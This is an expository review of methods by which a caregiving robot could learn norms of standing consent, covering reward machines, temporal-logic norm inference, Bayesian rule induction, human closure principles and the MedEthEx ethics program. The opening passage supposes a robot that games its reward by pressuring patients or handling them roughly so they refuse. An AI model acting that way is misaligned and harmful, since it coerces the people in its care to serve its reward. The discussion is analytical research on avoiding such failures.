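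Small changes to the reward can upset this balance, though. If the operator adds a bonus for completed washes, pressing again increases the robot's reward. If care drains the battery and the designer deducts reward for that, the robot earns more when patients refuse, and might learn to put them off by handling them roughly. The designer could also penalise pressing directly. In the earlier example, a robot that pressed whenever it lacked consent would do so on 25% of steps, so a penalty of k for each such step would reduce its average reward from 0.75 to 0.75 − 0.25k. If k were above 1, the robot would earn less than the 0.5 it could earn without pressing. But this works only for forms of pressure that the designer can detect.

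It may be safer to give the learner less control over the request. A nurse could ask for consent, or the robot could ask once, at a fixed time, in words it can't change. The robot could then influence the answer mainly through how well it had treated the patient.

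## Learning norms with memory from demonstrations

A designer can draw the two-node reward machine for standing consent only because they already know the norm. Patients in a particular care home may have unwritten expectations, such as that a yes given in the morning doesn't cover the evening. A robot that learns these by watching nurses has to work out what to remember as well as how to act on it. One of the two main methods is to search for a formula that appears to fit the nurses' behaviour. The other is to work out how much memory can be inferred from the behaviour, then build the smallest reward machine with that much memory.

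### Scoring a formula against random behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, introduced the norm inference method that the caregiving-robot paper builds on. The learner receives recorded demonstrations, a list of propositions such as consentGiven, and a model of the environment that includes the probability of each step. It receives no rewards. For each candidate formula in linear temporal logic, it does the following:

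1. It translates the formula into a finite-state machine called a deterministic Rabin automaton, which reads the propositions at each step and stores whatever the formula needs from the past.
2. It combines the automaton with the environment, so that each combined state consists of an environment state and an automaton node.
3. It calculates how badly the demonstrations violate the formula.
4. It calculates how badly random actions in the same environment would violate it, and subtracts this from the result of step 3.

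A lower final score means the formula explains the demonstrations better. The comparison with random behaviour eliminates trivial formulas. For example, "The robot gives care or it doesn't" is true of every recording, but it is equally true of random behaviour, so it scores 0.

To measure a violation, Kasenberg and Scheutz count the steps that would have to disappear from a recording for the rest to obey the formula. Later steps count for less:

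$$\text{Viol}_\varphi(\tau)=\min_{N}\sum_{t\in N}\gamma^t$$

τ is the recording, φ is the formula and N is a set of steps whose removal leaves a recording that satisfies φ. With γ = 0.9, removing steps 0 and 2 gives a total of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish a nurse who forgot the norm once from one who never followed it.

Kasenberg and colleagues intended to penalize long violations more than short ones, but their method may not do so for consent. Suppose a patient says stop, and the robot carries on for ten steps until the patient says yes again. Removing the single step in which the patient said stop leaves a recording that obeys the norm. Ignoring the patient for ten steps therefore gets no larger a penalty than ignoring the patient for one, apart from discounting. Counting the steps on which the robot acted wrongly would avoid this.

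The learner also favours shorter formulas, those with fewer symbols. It searches by genetic programming, which starts with a varied set of formulas, then repeatedly swaps parts between them and makes random changes. Kasenberg and Scheutz used 100 formulas and 50 generations. The search returns the formulas that no other formula beats on both fit and length, and the designer has to choose among them.

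### What the search found

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in two small simulated worlds, running the search 20 times for each version of the score. In one world, an agent tries to be in a good state but succeeds in only 1% of its attempts. When the score used only the states the agent reached, 18 of the 20 searches returned a formula that nothing could satisfy. When it also used the agent's actions, all 20 found the correct formula, "always good". This matters in care, where a nurse may keep offering water to a patient who rarely drinks. A learner that recorded only how much the patient drank would miss what the nurse was trying to do.

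The other world contained a vacuum-cleaning robot whose battery could run out. Its norm was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, which has the same "until" structure as each half of the consent norm. The search generated the correct formula but rejected it because "the room is always eventually clean" was shorter and scored slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas describe the behaviour better, since they produce the same demonstrations as the correct ones. However, the formulas could lead to different actions in a new situation, such as when somebody else offers to clean.

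Kasenberg and colleagues later tested norm inference on demonstrators who followed no norm. In each of 50 trials, they drew a reward for every cell of a four-by-four grid from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An agent that knew the rewards produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, moving in an unintended direction 20% of the time. The learner inferred formulas from these demonstrations, using one proposition per cell, and a planner then followed each formula. In many cases the planner earned almost as much reward as the demonstrator.

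The experiment shows that a formula can predict behaviour well even if it isn't the reason for the behaviour, so a good fit doesn't prove that a norm exists. The experiment doesn't test memory, because each reward depended only on the agent's current cell.

Temporal logic can express the consent norm, but Kasenberg and colleagues did not recover it from demonstrations because the search was too slow. The vacuum-cleaner problem had only 77 states and a target formula of five symbols, yet the search took about nine hours when the score used actions. The consent formula has 15 symbols. With the robot's three propositions and the usual operators, more than a trillion formulas of that length begin with "always", and a search like the one for the vacuum cleaner would examine about 5,000 candidates. Many of the trillion are equivalent, and genetic search improves on good candidates instead of sampling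 at random, but the gap is still very large.

A search that found only part of the norm could be dangerous. "After a yes, give care until a stop" takes seven symbols, while "after a stop, give no care until a yes" takes eight because it needs a "not". In the robot's model the two signals are equally common, so the two halves should fit about equally well. A preference for short formulas would then favour the half that requires care over the half that protects a patient who has withdrawn consent.

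Kasenberg and colleagues mention a faster method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, but it handles only formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. Standing consent has no such limit, since a yes may last for any length of time.

### Working out what a machine must remember

Reward-machine learning starts from the behaviour instead of from candidate formulas. Suppose a nurse beside a silent patient carries on washing if the patient last said yes, and waits if the patient last said stop. If the two situations are otherwise the same, the nurse must be remembering something, and any machine that reproduces the behaviour needs memory too.

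Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, turn this idea into an algorithm. The learner sees the demonstrator's states and actions and knows which event each state represents, but it sees neither the rewards nor the nodes. Let π(a | s, σ) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s after a history of events σ, and let δ(σ) be the node that the machine reaches after that history. Then:

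$$\pi(a\mid s,\sigma)\neq\pi(a\mid s,\sigma')\;\Rightarrow\;\delta(\sigma)\neq\delta(\sigma')$$

If the demonstrator behaves differently in the same state after two histories, the histories must lead to different nodes. But the same behavior doesn't show that they lead to the same node, because a nurse might do the same thing after both histories and still remember the difference and act on it later.

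The algorithm collects every pair of histories that must lead to different nodes and passes these pairs to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no values that meet a list of constraints. Each value represents whether a particular event moves the machine from one particular node to another. The constraints require that each event leads from each node to exactly one node, and that the two histories in every pair end at different nodes. The algorithm tries one node, then two, and so on until the solver succeeds, which gives the smallest machine that fits. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then finds the rewards, using the combination of state and node as its state.

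### How much history is enough

A demonstrator could in principle behave consistently for a thousand steps and then reveal a new distinction. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

$$|S|\,u^2$$

are enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is the largest number of nodes that the true machine could have. Given the demonstrator's policy to that depth, the algorithm finds a machine that produces the same behaviour after histories of any length.

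In the proof, the true machine and the learned machine run side by side in the same environment. There are at most |S| × u × u combinations of a state and two nodes, one from each machine, so a longer history must repeat a combination. Cutting out the loop between the repeats doesn't change the final state or either machine's final node. If two long histories needed different nodes in one machine but not in the other, the same would therefore be true of two short histories.

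For the caregiving robot, with six states and at most two nodes, this gives 6 × 2² = 24 steps. If the designers allowed for four nodes, in case the norm had extra conditions, the length would be 96 steps. These lengths guarantee success, but shorter ones may be enough. In one of Shehab and colleagues' tests, a robot had to patrol four rooms in order. With 16 states and four nodes, the theorem gives 256 steps, but six were enough to identify the machine.

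The theorem assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's full policy to the required depth, meaning the probability of every action in every state after every possible history. A finite set of recordings can't provide that. Over 24 steps, the patient's signals alone could form about 282 billion different sequences, whereas the earlier experiment on the caregiving robot used 30 recordings. Estimated probabilities also vary by chance. A nurse who gives care 90% of the time after either of two histories might be recorded giving it nine times out of ten after one and eight after the other. A learner that treated this difference as real would create a node for a distinction the nurse never made.

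The later journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results to learners that have only demonstrations from an optimal policy. Its examples include a robotic arm and real data from experiments with mice.

### Why careful demonstrators can be uninformative

Another problem arises in the robot's six-state model. As long as the demonstrator makes no mistakes, the last action recorded in each state serves as memory, so no two histories conflict. The solver would therefore return a one-node machine, which has no memory. The next stage would then fail as it did in the caregiving-robot experiment, because such a machine gives each state a single reward.

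Shehab and colleagues avoid this by assuming a demonstrator who has some probability of taking any action, and so sometimes slips and recovers. Recordings of real care might contain the necessary evidence without any mistakes. Suppose a patient says "stop" and later starts to fall. The nurse catches them and lets go once they are steady. The nurse doesn't keep touching the patient, even though the patient is silent, which shows that the earlier "stop" still matters. Recordings of only routine washes would not include this evidence.

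### Speed and the cost of shortcuts

The solver took 0.48 to 6.97 seconds on Shehab and colleagues' examples, which had nine to 60 states. Norm inference took hours, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the solver's time excludes preparing the constraints. In one block-stacking task, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour.

Shehab and colleagues turned their slowest run of the patrol task into the fastest by assuming that repeating an event never changes the machine's state again. This reduced the number of conflicting pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 6.97 to 0.81 seconds. The assumption suits simple standing consent, where a second yes changes nothing and silence leaves consent in place. But it would prevent a robot from learning that consent lapses after ten silent steps, because the machine needs to change state as it counts the silences.

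Other learners infer machines from recorded rewards. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that their method is up to 1,000 times faster than earlier methods of this kind. Recordings of nurses contain no rewards, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

Wu and colleagues also show that the smallest machine that predicts rewards may not store enough information for an agent to choose its actions. In their example, an agent must find a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The reward depends only on whether the agent has visited the toilet, so the smallest reward machine records nothing about the key. But an agent that can't see whether it is carrying the key needs to remember. They add a second machine that stores whatever is needed to predict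 the next observation. A care robot might likewise need one memory for consent and another for whether it has fetched the hoist.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

A probabilistic approach can tolerate inconsistent demonstrators. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, assume the Boltzmann model of a person who usually but not always picks the better action. They attach to each recorded action the history of events that preceded it. For any candidate reward machine R, that history determines the current node, so the learner can calculate how likely the recorded actions D would be if the demonstrator were following R. Bayes' rule then gives

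$$P(R\mid D)\propto P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$$

where P(R) is the candidate's probability before the learner sees any recordings. Topper and colleagues give more weight to machines in which most events leave the node unchanged and most rewards are zero. The first preference suits standing consent.

The learner searches for a probable machine using simulated annealing. It starts with a random machine and repeatedly alters some of its arrows and rewards. It always accepts a change that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that worsens it, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a machine that is better than similar machines but not the best overall. As the search continues, the changes become smaller and the learner becomes less likely to accept a change that worsens the score.

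Topper and colleagues tested this on three grid tasks. The table compares the noisy expert's average reward per run with that of a learner trained on the inferred machine.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge while avoiding hazards | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Choose between weak and strong coffee | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

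The learner did better than the expert on two tasks because it inferred what the expert was aiming for without copying the expert's errors. Nurses who are sometimes slow to stop could similarly teach a care robot to stop at once. But the robot would need a lot of data. The expert's demonstrations contained between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, compared with 900 in each trial of the consent experiment.

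The designer also has to tell the learner how many nodes the machine has and which reward values are possible. With two nodes, two reward values and the six states of the robot's model as events, there are about 17 million ways to fill in the machine. That is far fewer than the trillion formulas, but a designer who knew that two nodes were enough would already know a lot about the norm.

### Asking about particular histories

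A learner that can ask questions can seek out revealing situations instead of waiting for them. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay developed such a method in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026). It starts with short histories and finds many machines that fit them. It then looks for two longer histories that end at the same node in about half of these machines and at different nodes in the rest, and checks what the demonstrator would do after each history. If the actions differ, the learner can discard every machine that put the two histories at the same node, but if the actions are the same, it can't discard any.

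In a patrol task, 1,152 candidate machines fitted histories of six steps. The learner lengthened the histories one step at a time and checked up to 250 pairs at each length. In the better of two configurations, it had narrowed the candidates to the correct machine, apart from the names of its parts, by 13 steps in 96.6% of 30 trials. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained. Checking every history took 7,186 seconds and used 24.76 gigabytes of memory for the conflicting pairs, while the selective method took 3,545 seconds and used 0.147 gigabytes.

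To learn about consent, the learner could ask a nurse directly about the rare case: "The patient said stop, you caught them when they fell, and now they are steady and silent. Do you carry on with the wash?" The experiments didn't involve people, however. The learner looked up answers in a complete policy, whereas a nurse may give a wrong answer or one that doesn't match what they do in practice. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation, not yet a practical system.

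The 2026 method also infers which events matter from the states while it infers the machine, so designers don't have to specify them. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) likewise identifies the key events and the machine together, for robots that learn from camera images. This would help where nobody knows the norm in advance, but the designers would then have to check what the events mean. A learner might identify the bathroom door closing as a key event, because nurses usually close it after a patient says yes.

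### Learning by trial and error, and memory in neural networks

A robot may have difficulty learning by trial and error to follow a norm about the order of events, even when it is given the norm. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) describes norms as fulfilled, violated or neutral at any moment. One example is that a buyer should get the goods before paying. A norm like this is often neutral, which leaves the robot without feedback. When a reward arrives, the robot has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it, and this gets harder as the delay grows. If a robot had to choose correctly between two actions ten times in a row before it received any reward, random exploration would succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average. Tomic and colleagues reduce the problem by generating rewards automatically from the status of each norm, but somebody must first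 write the norms down.

Needing memory makes trial and error harder too. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper, notes that reinforcement learning methods often perform poorly when an agent can't observe everything it needs, because it then has to remember past observations. The usual remedy is a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of numbers, or a network with a separate memory store. Unlike the methods above, these networks don't require anyone to specify the number of nodes or list the relevant events, which is an advantage when the norm is unfamiliar.

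The disadvantage of a recurrent network is that it may have no single number that represents "this patient has consented". With a two-node machine, a designer can read the starting node and every arrow directly, and can change the starting node if it is wrong without retraining. To find the same error in a recurrent network, the designer would have to test its behaviour after many histories or study its internal numbers, and correcting it would probably require more training.

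This advantage covers only the memory. A robot still needs something, often a neural network, to turn sound and images into the events that the machine reads. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that learning propositions from raw sensory data could make their system harder to interpret. A designer might understand every arrow in the machine for standing consent and still not know why the robot detected a "yes".

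## What observed behaviour leaves undecided

Nurses who follow the norms of a ward do only permitted things, so recordings of their work contain no examples of what the norms forbid. Suppose a robot watches recordings of a hundred morning rounds and never sees a nurse open a patient's bedside drawer. Opening it may be forbidden without the patient's consent. It may also be pointless, because the nurses keep everything they need on a trolley, or just unusual, because they need something from the drawer only twice a year. The robot can't tell which from the recordings alone, but it still has to decide whether to treat opening the drawer as forbidden.

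### Treating anything unseen as forbidden

Scheutz and Little use a cautious default rule. For each state in the demonstrations, their learner sorts the actions as follows:

- If the demonstrators always took the same action, that action is obligatory.
- If they took different actions, each of those actions is permitted.
- Any action that nobody took is forbidden, unless the learner has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

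The learner then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

They tested the rule in a simulated supermarket. The demonstrator was an agent that had learned to reach the shopping baskets from anywhere in the shop. In training, it lost 1 point per step and 50 per norm violation, and gained 1,000 on arrival. From 1,000 of its trips, the learner found a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 positions that mattered. With so few choices left, the learner reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable.

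Most of those 278 obligations are probably not norms. None of the 12 norms that the simulation monitors, such as those against shoplifting and bumping into people, requires a shopper to take a particular route. The demonstrator lost a point for every step, so it took short routes, and the learner recorded those routes as obligations. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that "obligatory" may mean only "best" and "forbidden" only "suboptimal". Confusing best actions with obligatory ones does little harm while the robot is fetching a basket, but it matters more when the robot explains its actions, because it would cite an obligation that doesn't exist.

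A second algorithm looks for more general obligations by comparing whole shopping trips. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, pick up items, pay and leave. Paying is a real norm of the shop, but getting a basket isn't, since the simulation also lets shoppers use carts. The shoppers used baskets on both recorded trips, but that doesn't show that carts are forbidden.

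The default rule also assumes that every action has its intended result. If a patient slips and the robot ends up in a state that no demonstrator visited, every action there is unobserved and therefore forbidden, including doing nothing. This is the contradiction that von Wright found in the rule "whatever is not permitted is forbidden". Scheutz and Little discuss letting the robot try actions until it gets back to a familiar state, but this would be unsafe while it was holding a frail patient.

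The rule can even lead a robot to act without consent. The three-state version of the caregiving robot's model records only yes, stop or silence. When the patient is silent, nurses who respect standing consent wash or hold back depending on what the patient said earlier. The learner records both actions in the same state and marks both as permitted, so the robot may wash a silent patient who has refused. The rule protects the patient only if the state records whether consent stands. If one nurse carries on after "stop" even once, the rule also permits carrying on, and no number of correct demonstrations afterwards will reverse that.

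### How people fill the gaps

The opposite default permits anything that nobody has forbidden. Psychologists have tested when people adopt each default, and call both "closure principles" because each closes the gaps in a set of rules.

In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told 80 adults about a farm with four coloured barns and a book containing only two rules for its mice. Half read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and half read that mice must not visit either. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, which the rules didn't mention. The average rating was 1.93 after permissions and 5.74 after prohibitions. Another 40 people read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. Their ratings varied widely and averaged 4.02, which isn't significantly different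 from the midpoint.

The study repeated earlier work in *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018), which attributes the pattern to what people expect of a teacher. They expect a helpful teacher who knows the rules to mention the most informative ones. If mice may go almost anywhere, listing the exceptions is quickest, so a list of prohibitions suggests that everything else is allowed. One participant quoted in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) reasoned that a rule would have mentioned the green barn if it were off limits. *How to Formalize Different Types of Norms in Multi-agent Systems* describes the same logic in many formal rule systems, where an explicit permission implies that a prohibition already exists or that people assume one.

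The two defaults aren't equally strong. People who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to treat unmentioned acts as allowed, though Nichols and Gaus found this tendency was weaker when the act could do harm. In two of Gaus and Nichols's studies, people who had learned only permissions gave answers that didn't differ significantly from chance. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports that, unlike adults, children who learned prohibitions remained restrictive about new acts until age five.

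A robot can't simply copy these habits when it learns from recordings. The restrictive inference makes sense if somebody chose the examples to teach the rules, but a nurse on a morning round is just trying to get the work done. The permissive inference suits consent even less, because a patient who says "don't touch my left shoulder" hasn't agreed to everything else. Gaus and Nichols defend the permissive default for social morality because it lets an open society explore new situations as they arise. That is a good reason to let a robot try a new route to the linen cupboard, but a poor one to let it try a new way of handling a patient, who could be harmed.

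Examples also leave open how far a rule extends. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the size principle, by which the narrower of two hypotheses that fit the examples is more probable, other things being equal. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) gives the example of a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting less than 6. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as a ten-sided one, since (10/6)¹² ≈ 460.

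*Learning social rules* (2016) describes some experiments in which people saw examples of violations where someone's action caused a certain outcome. People extended the rule to other ways of causing such outcomes, but not to failing to prevent them. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that a single example was enough. They suggest that people expect a new rule to be about acts because most rules people have learned are.

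Reading a permission narrowly is cautious because it lets the robot do less, but reading a prohibition narrowly lets the robot do more. A robot that saw only examples of robots wrongly touching patients might learn not to touch patients without consent, but not learn to call a nurse when another robot does so.

The size principle also depends on how the examples arose. Suppose a patient has agreed to ten washes, all on weekdays. If their consent covered every day and the washes fell on random days, the chance of all ten falling on weekdays would be (5/7)¹⁰, or about 3%, so the robot would have some reason to think weekends are excluded. But if the robot works only on weekdays, all ten washes would fall on weekdays whatever the patient had agreed to.

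### Weighing what people don't do

The alternative to a fixed default is to ask how likely people would be to do something if it were allowed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that does this. It assumes that other agents pursue their own interests while following a shared set of norms. It updates the probability of each candidate norm by Bayes' rule, so when agents pass up something they would want, norms that forbid it become more probable.

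Suppose nurses could save time by cutting through a patient's room, and would do so on 60% of trips if it were allowed. The probability of ten trips without the shortcut, if it is allowed, is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. If they would open the bedside drawer on only 1% of visits even when allowed to, the probability of ten visits without opening it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The table shows what a robot should conclude if it initially considers each act equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, and assumes that nobody does a forbidden act.

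| Act | How often nurses would do it if allowed | Probability of ten absences if allowed | Probability that it is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the room | 60% | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| Sit on the bed | 10% | 0.35 | 74% |
| Open the drawer | 1% | 0.90 | 53% |
| Store every word the patient mutters in sleep | 0% | 1 | 50% |

The robot would need to see 293 visits in which nobody opens the drawer to become 95% sure that opening it is forbidden. No number of visits would help with the last row, because a robot can do many things that nurses couldn't or wouldn't do even if they were allowed. Recordings of nurses contain no evidence about whether patients would object to those things.

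This approach also handles lapses better. If the robot assumes that nurses break the norm on 2% of trips, then after ten trips without the shortcut and one with it, the odds still favour the prohibition by about 260 to 1. Under Scheutz and Little's rule, that one trip would have been enough to classify the shortcut as permitted.

But the learner has to predict correctly what people would do if there were no norm. If nurses avoid the room because its floor is slippery, the figure of 60% is wrong, and the robot will infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner made errors of this kind in experiments where agents gathered apples beside a river whose pollution slowed the apples' regrowth. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. The learner had 68 candidate norms and watched the agents for 300 steps, whereas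 earlier methods that learned from punishment without a model of the world had needed millions.

By the end, the learner had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, the second figure fell to 6%. Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones, because the learner judged each candidate separately. A rule that applies when the river is over 40% polluted, for example, looks much like one that applies at 30%. Others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never became very dirty, and the learner concluded that nobody may move when pollution exceeds 55%. Similarly, if a ward's generator had always prevented power cuts, a care robot could learn never to move during one.

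The learner also missed a real duty. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, often concluding that there was no duty when the duty was just hard to fulfil. On a short-staffed ward where nurses often don't ask for consent, a robot could likewise conclude that nobody has to ask.

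Two features of the method need changing before it could handle consent. First, it pools evidence from everyone, assuming they share the same norms. That works for a ward-wide norm such as "don't wash people without their consent", but not for the terms that each patient sets. If one patient wants the door shut and another wants it open, their combined record supports neither condition. Second, the learner starts with a low probability for every norm and obeys only those it has become confident in, so in practice it permits anything it hasn't learned is forbidden. The Bayesian method therefore still needs a default rule wherever the evidence is weak, and for touching patients a designer would have to reverse the current one, so that the robot holds back until it is confident that it has permission.

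### When different norms fit the same behaviour

Even complete knowledge of a demonstrator's behaviour may not be enough to identify the norm. Shehab and colleagues show this in the block-stacking task, where more than 1,000 reward machines fitted the behaviour. A robot has to stack three coloured blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, without passing through arrangement d. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step afterwards. If it passes through d, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing.

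After either a breach or a success, nothing the robot does affects its reward, so it moves blocks at random. Because its behaviour is the same in both cases, the algorithm has no evidence that the true machine separates these two outcomes. When the algorithm could use four nodes, the number in the true machine, it found over 1,000 ways to arrange them. With three nodes, it found only one, ignoring differences in node names.

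That smaller machine can still steer the robot away from d, but it can't record that the robot went there. The demonstrator behaves one way before reaching a, another way between a and b, and at random once it has succeeded or failed. Three nodes are just enough for these behaviours, so success and breach have to share one, and being in that node doesn't show which of them happened. The rewards for the steps into that node can still preserve the prohibition. With the task's discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10, so one-time rewards of 10 for completing the task and 0.2 for entering d would give the robot the same reason to avoid d.

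This loss is harmless for a robot that only has to avoid a breach, but a care robot also needs to respond to one. Suppose a learner merged a wash that the patient agreed to with one that continued after "stop", because the nurses in the recordings moved on to the next patient in both cases. The robot might still avoid washing after "stop", but an auditor couldn't tell from the robot's node whether it had. Nothing would trigger a duty to report the breach, either. If nurses reported their breaches, their behaviour in the two cases would differ and the learner would have to add a node, but only if somebody had recorded a nurse breaking the norm.

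The choice here rested on a preference for the smallest machine, not on evidence about the norm. Distinguishing between competing machines requires tests in situations where their predictions differ. If two machines always produce the same behaviour, some other kind of evidence is needed.

### Consent that leaves no trace

Recordings don't capture some facts about consent. If a nurse threatens to withhold a patient's meal and the recording starts later, the patient's yes may look and sound exactly like one given freely. When a recording is equally likely whether the yes was coerced or free, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each explanation unchanged, even after a thousand such recordings.

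An auditor may learn more from a whole ward's records than from any one recording. If patients who felt free to refuse would do so 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no refusals in 200 requests would be about 0.00004. A record like that should make the auditor suspect pressure, although the staff might also have failed to record refusals, or have learned to ask only when they expected a yes.

Private arrangements cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a patient has told a nurse to come in each morning without knocking, but the recordings show only the nurse walking in. A learner may conclude that nobody has to knock, and under Scheutz and Little's rule it would conclude that walking in is obligatory. The better nurses know their patients, the more of their permissions will come from conversations like this, so recordings of trusted staff could teach a robot to ask permission too rarely.

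Recorded washes may include no withdrawals of consent because none happened. If patients withdraw consent during 1% of washes, there is a 37% chance that 100 recorded washes include no withdrawal. If a patient withdraws consent after a robot has learned from such recordings, a robot that permits whatever nobody has forbidden may carry on washing, while one that forbids whatever it hasn't seen isn't permitted to do anything, including let go.

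A learned reward machine may also handle "stop" wrongly if the data contains no withdrawal of consent. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm requires every event to lead somewhere from every node, even if the event never occurs in the data. With two nodes, "consent" and "no consent", the solver can draw the arrows for "stop" in four ways, all of which fit the data equally well. Only one of these makes "stop" always lead to "no consent", and another makes it always lead to "consent". Designers can prevent this by fixing the arrows for "stop" themselves before the robot starts learning.

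## Learning permissions from judgments, instructions and past choices

People could tell a robot much of what recordings leave out. A patient can say whether the robot may open the bedside drawer, and an ethicist can say what a nurse should do when a patient refuses treatment out of fear. The ethicist may know the most about ethics in general, but has usually never met the patient. Researchers have built machines that learn from instructions, answers to questions, experts' judgments and a person's earlier decisions.

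### Ethicists' judgments about refusals

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe MedEthEx, an early program that advises health workers on a single dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program's options don't include forcing treatment. Deciding when to keep asking also matters for a robot that can gain by pressing patients to agree.

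An ethicist scores both options on three duties. Scores for nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and beneficence (doing good) run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The score for respecting autonomy is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is. A fully autonomous patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, medication or irrational fears. With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, the dilemma has 18 possible cases, and MedEthEx learned from four of them. The table lists the scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

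| The refusal | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A patient refuses a medicine that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| A patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would add a few months, convinced that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
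| A patient whom a facial growth has made an outcast refuses simple surgery, apparently out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. It subtracts one option's scores from the other's. If Δh, Δb and Δa are the differences for harm, benefit and autonomy, the learned principle prefers the first option when at least one of these lines is true:

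- Δa ≥ 3
- Δh ≥ −1, Δb ≥ −3 and Δa ≥ −1
- Δh ≥ 1 and Δa ≥ −2
- Δb ≥ 3 and Δa ≥ −2

Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or the loss of a large benefit. Across all 18 cases, the worker would accept all nine fully autonomous refusals and two of the other nine, and would try again in the remaining seven. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which the program can't work out. The health worker has to enter that judgment, although most of what makes a decision autonomous is hard for anyone but the patient to see.

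The principle also depends heavily on the case of the false rumours, the only one from which the program learns that a moderate benefit isn't enough to justify trying again. Some doctors would surely want to correct the rumours. If the ethicists had agreed with them, MedEthEx would have learned to challenge ill-informed refusals of moderate benefits too.

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions because an intuition isn't an argument, and because experiments have found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. They add that professionals' intuitions are no more reliable than anyone else's, though their evidence is indirect, since the review they cite compares ethicists' behaviour with their stated beliefs. They also point out that the method doesn't settle cases where experts disagree. Anderson and colleagues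 accept this limit and would pass such decisions to the human user. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine sometimes has to choose, because doing nothing is a choice too. That is true in an emergency, but when a patient refuses a wash, the robot can usually leave them alone while it fetches a nurse.

They also object that scores make a person's autonomy depend on how much others stand to gain. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. To rule this out, a system that added up scores would have to rate the violation of her autonomy at about −10,001, though −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is the same problem as setting a penalty high enough, but the objection only partly applies to MedEthEx, which doesn't add up its scores. Under the first line of its principle, a fully autonomous refusal overrides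 any amount of good the treatment would do.

Hooker and Kim would make informed consent a condition in the machine's rules. They discuss a system that reminds a patient to take medicine. The Andersons held that, out of respect for autonomy, the system should not notify a supervisor if the patient skips a dose that would only have made them more comfortable. Hooker and Kim think notifying interferes with autonomy only if it stops the patient from doing something they plan to do, for example because they would lose privileges. In that case, the system may notify the supervisor only if the patient agreed to this beforehand, understood the consequences and had realistic alternatives.

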